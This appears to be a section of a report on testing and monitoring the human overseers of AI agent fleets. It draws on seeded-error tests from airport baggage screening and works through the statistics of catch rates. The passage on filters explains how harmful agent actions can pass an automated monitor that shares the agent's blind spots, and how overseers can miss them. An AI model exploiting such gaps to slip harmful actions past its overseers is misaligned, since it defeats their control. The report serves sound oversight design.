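### Simulated surges and trials with the intended overseers

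A surge simulation can start with a recording of an ordinary week's requests. Engineers replay it with problems added, such as every agent asking within the same ten minutes, an overseer off sick or a third of the requests going missing. They can run thousands of variations on a computer to find out when queues grow too long and whether the safe defaults work. These runs can't measure how many errors a tired person will miss, so engineers then need to test the worst cases with people.

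The participants in a simulation test should be the people who will oversee the system, with the training and other duties they will have on the job. A developer's own engineers know the system too well to stand in for them. The simulation also has to include everything the overseers would face during a fault. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX, for example, left out the alerts that confused the accident crews.

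Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, give a further reason for testing people and software together. Traditional hazard assessment assigns an assurance level to each function but doesn't show in detail whether the whole operation is safe. The operation's safety depends on how the AI system, the operators and their surroundings affect each other during normal variation and failures.

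Stroeve and colleagues propose a seven-step assessment that designers repeat as a system matures. Designers rate ten areas, including safety, human factors and efficiency, as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and must record any trade-offs between them. Pausing 24 agents during a surge, for example, might be only tolerable for efficiency but necessary for safety. Early assessment helps because it is easier to change what triggers a request before the rest of the design depends on it. The framework was developed for aviation and excludes generative AI, so using it for coding agents would need further work.

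### Seeded errors in baggage screening

A *seeded error test* inserts known errors into an overseer's normal work to measure how many the overseer catches. Many airports have long done this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the planted image removed.

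The best evidence that the scores are valid comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). It analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more planted images were also more likely to detect the real items.

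The scores reached a reasonable reliability of 0.7 after about 100 images per screener, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% on average. At that reliability, 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. If the images are so easy that nearly everyone catches nearly everything, most of the differences in scores are due to chance.

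The authors recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. The standard formula for longer tests is

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

where k is how many times longer the new test is. Starting from 0.7 at 100 images, a reliability of 0.8 needs about 170 images and 0.9 needs almost 390. An employer who disciplined an overseer over 20 planted errors would be relying largely on luck.

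### How many planted errors are enough?

To accept or reject a whole system, an assessor needs to know how precisely the test measures the team's catch rate. If the team catches 80% of the planted errors, its true rate could plausibly lie within these ranges:

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
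| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

A team therefore has to catch at least 87 out of 100, not just 80, to show with 95% confidence that it meets an 80% requirement. A team whose true rate is 90% would pass this test about 88% of the time, but one whose true rate is 85% would pass only about a third of the time. A developer who wants to pass needs either a team whose true rate is well above 80% or a larger test.

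Collecting 100 results on planted errors takes much longer for people overseeing AI agents than for people screening bags. If 3% of items contain planted errors, overseers have to review about 3,300 items to encounter 100 of them. A screener who sees five bags a minute reviews that many in 11 hours. The five people overseeing coding agents review a combined 80 requests an hour, so the team would need about 42 hours. Collecting 100 results for each person would take more than five working weeks.

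Planting more errors would speed up the test but make it less realistic. People tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the test can overstate how well overseers perform.

Planted errors can look artificial too. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. After correcting for how the images were chosen, the study found that 34% contained visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of images of bags. Screeners might learn to spot the flaws instead of the threats. A reviewer could also learn to recognise planted coding errors by their style, so test designers should use real past errors where they can.

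If the test measures only the share of planted errors that overseers catch, an overseer who objects to everything would score 100%. The test should therefore include outputs known to be correct and count how many the overseers reject. Someone also has to remove any planted error the overseers miss before it does damage. A fault planted in a payments program would be real, unlike the guns in airport screening tests, which exist only as images on the screen.

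### Filters that decide what people see

Developers can reduce supervisors' workload by having an automated monitor screen the system's actions and pass on only the suspicious ones. Suppose 100 of an agent fleet's 10,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Supervisors then review 585 actions instead of 10,000, and about 15% of the actions they review are harmful instead of 1%. They can give each action more attention, and they may also be more alert because harmful actions come up more often.

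The ten harmful actions that the monitor clears never reach a person. More will get through if the monitor has the same blind spots as the system it watches, for instance because both use the same underlying model. Suppose the agents ask for help with 60 of the 100 harmful actions. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions in general should catch 36 of the other 40 and let four through. But the agents didn't ask about those 40 because the actions looked harmless to them. If the actions look harmless to the monitor as well, it might catch only 20 and let the other 20 through.

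Filters also leave people with the hardest cases. Suppose 60 of the 80 requests an hour in the earlier example are easy and take one minute each, while the other 20 are hard and take five. A filter that handles all the easy ones cuts requests by 75% but work by only 38%, from 160 minutes to 100. An employer who cut the team in proportion to the number of requests would leave one or two people with enough work for three. Those people would also lose the routine cases from which they learn what normal work looks like.

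In MASAI, the AI system decided only whether an examination needed a second reader, so one radiologist could still notice a mistake by the AI. Keeping a person on every case is safer than removing people altogether, but it saves less work and is impractical when agents take thousands of actions an hour.

Where the filter does remove people, the developer has to test what it discards. Random checks need a large sample. In the example above, the monitor clears 9,415 actions, of which ten are harmful. An auditor who checked 300 of the cleared actions would find nothing wrong almost three-quarters of the time. Finding no errors in 300 checks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 94 harmful actions. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free checks. Planting errors before the filter is usually more efficient, and it tests the filter and the overseers together.

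### Monitoring in service

Results from trials can go out of date as the system, its users or the staff change, so a requirement should specify what happens when performance drops. At many European airports, screeners who detect too few planted images must have extra training and pass a test before they go back to screening. This works when the problem is one person, but if the whole team is missing errors because an AI system gives them too much work, the operator should reduce the system's use.

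The operator has to allow for chance when setting the trigger. Suppose it plants 100 errors over a working week and reduces the number of agents whenever the team catches fewer than 80. A team whose true catch rate is exactly 80% would set off the trigger in 44% of weeks. Lowering the trigger to 72 or fewer would cut that to about 3%. A fall in the catch rate to 60% would still almost certainly set it off within a week, but a fall to 70% would be missed in about 30% of weeks.

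A weekly count is too slow to catch a surge, so the operator also needs a trigger based on queue length or waiting time that acts within minutes. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after requests surged. An automatic rule could pause new work as soon as requests wait longer than the trials showed to be safe. The operator still needs the weekly count because the quick trigger would not detect overseers who keep up with the queue by approving everything.

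Monitoring can also justify relaxing a limit. In the 2023 study, the aviation authorities allowed hour-long screening sessions on condition that the researchers regularly checked detection and stopped immediately if security was at risk. A developer who thinks a limit is too strict could ask for a trial on similar terms.
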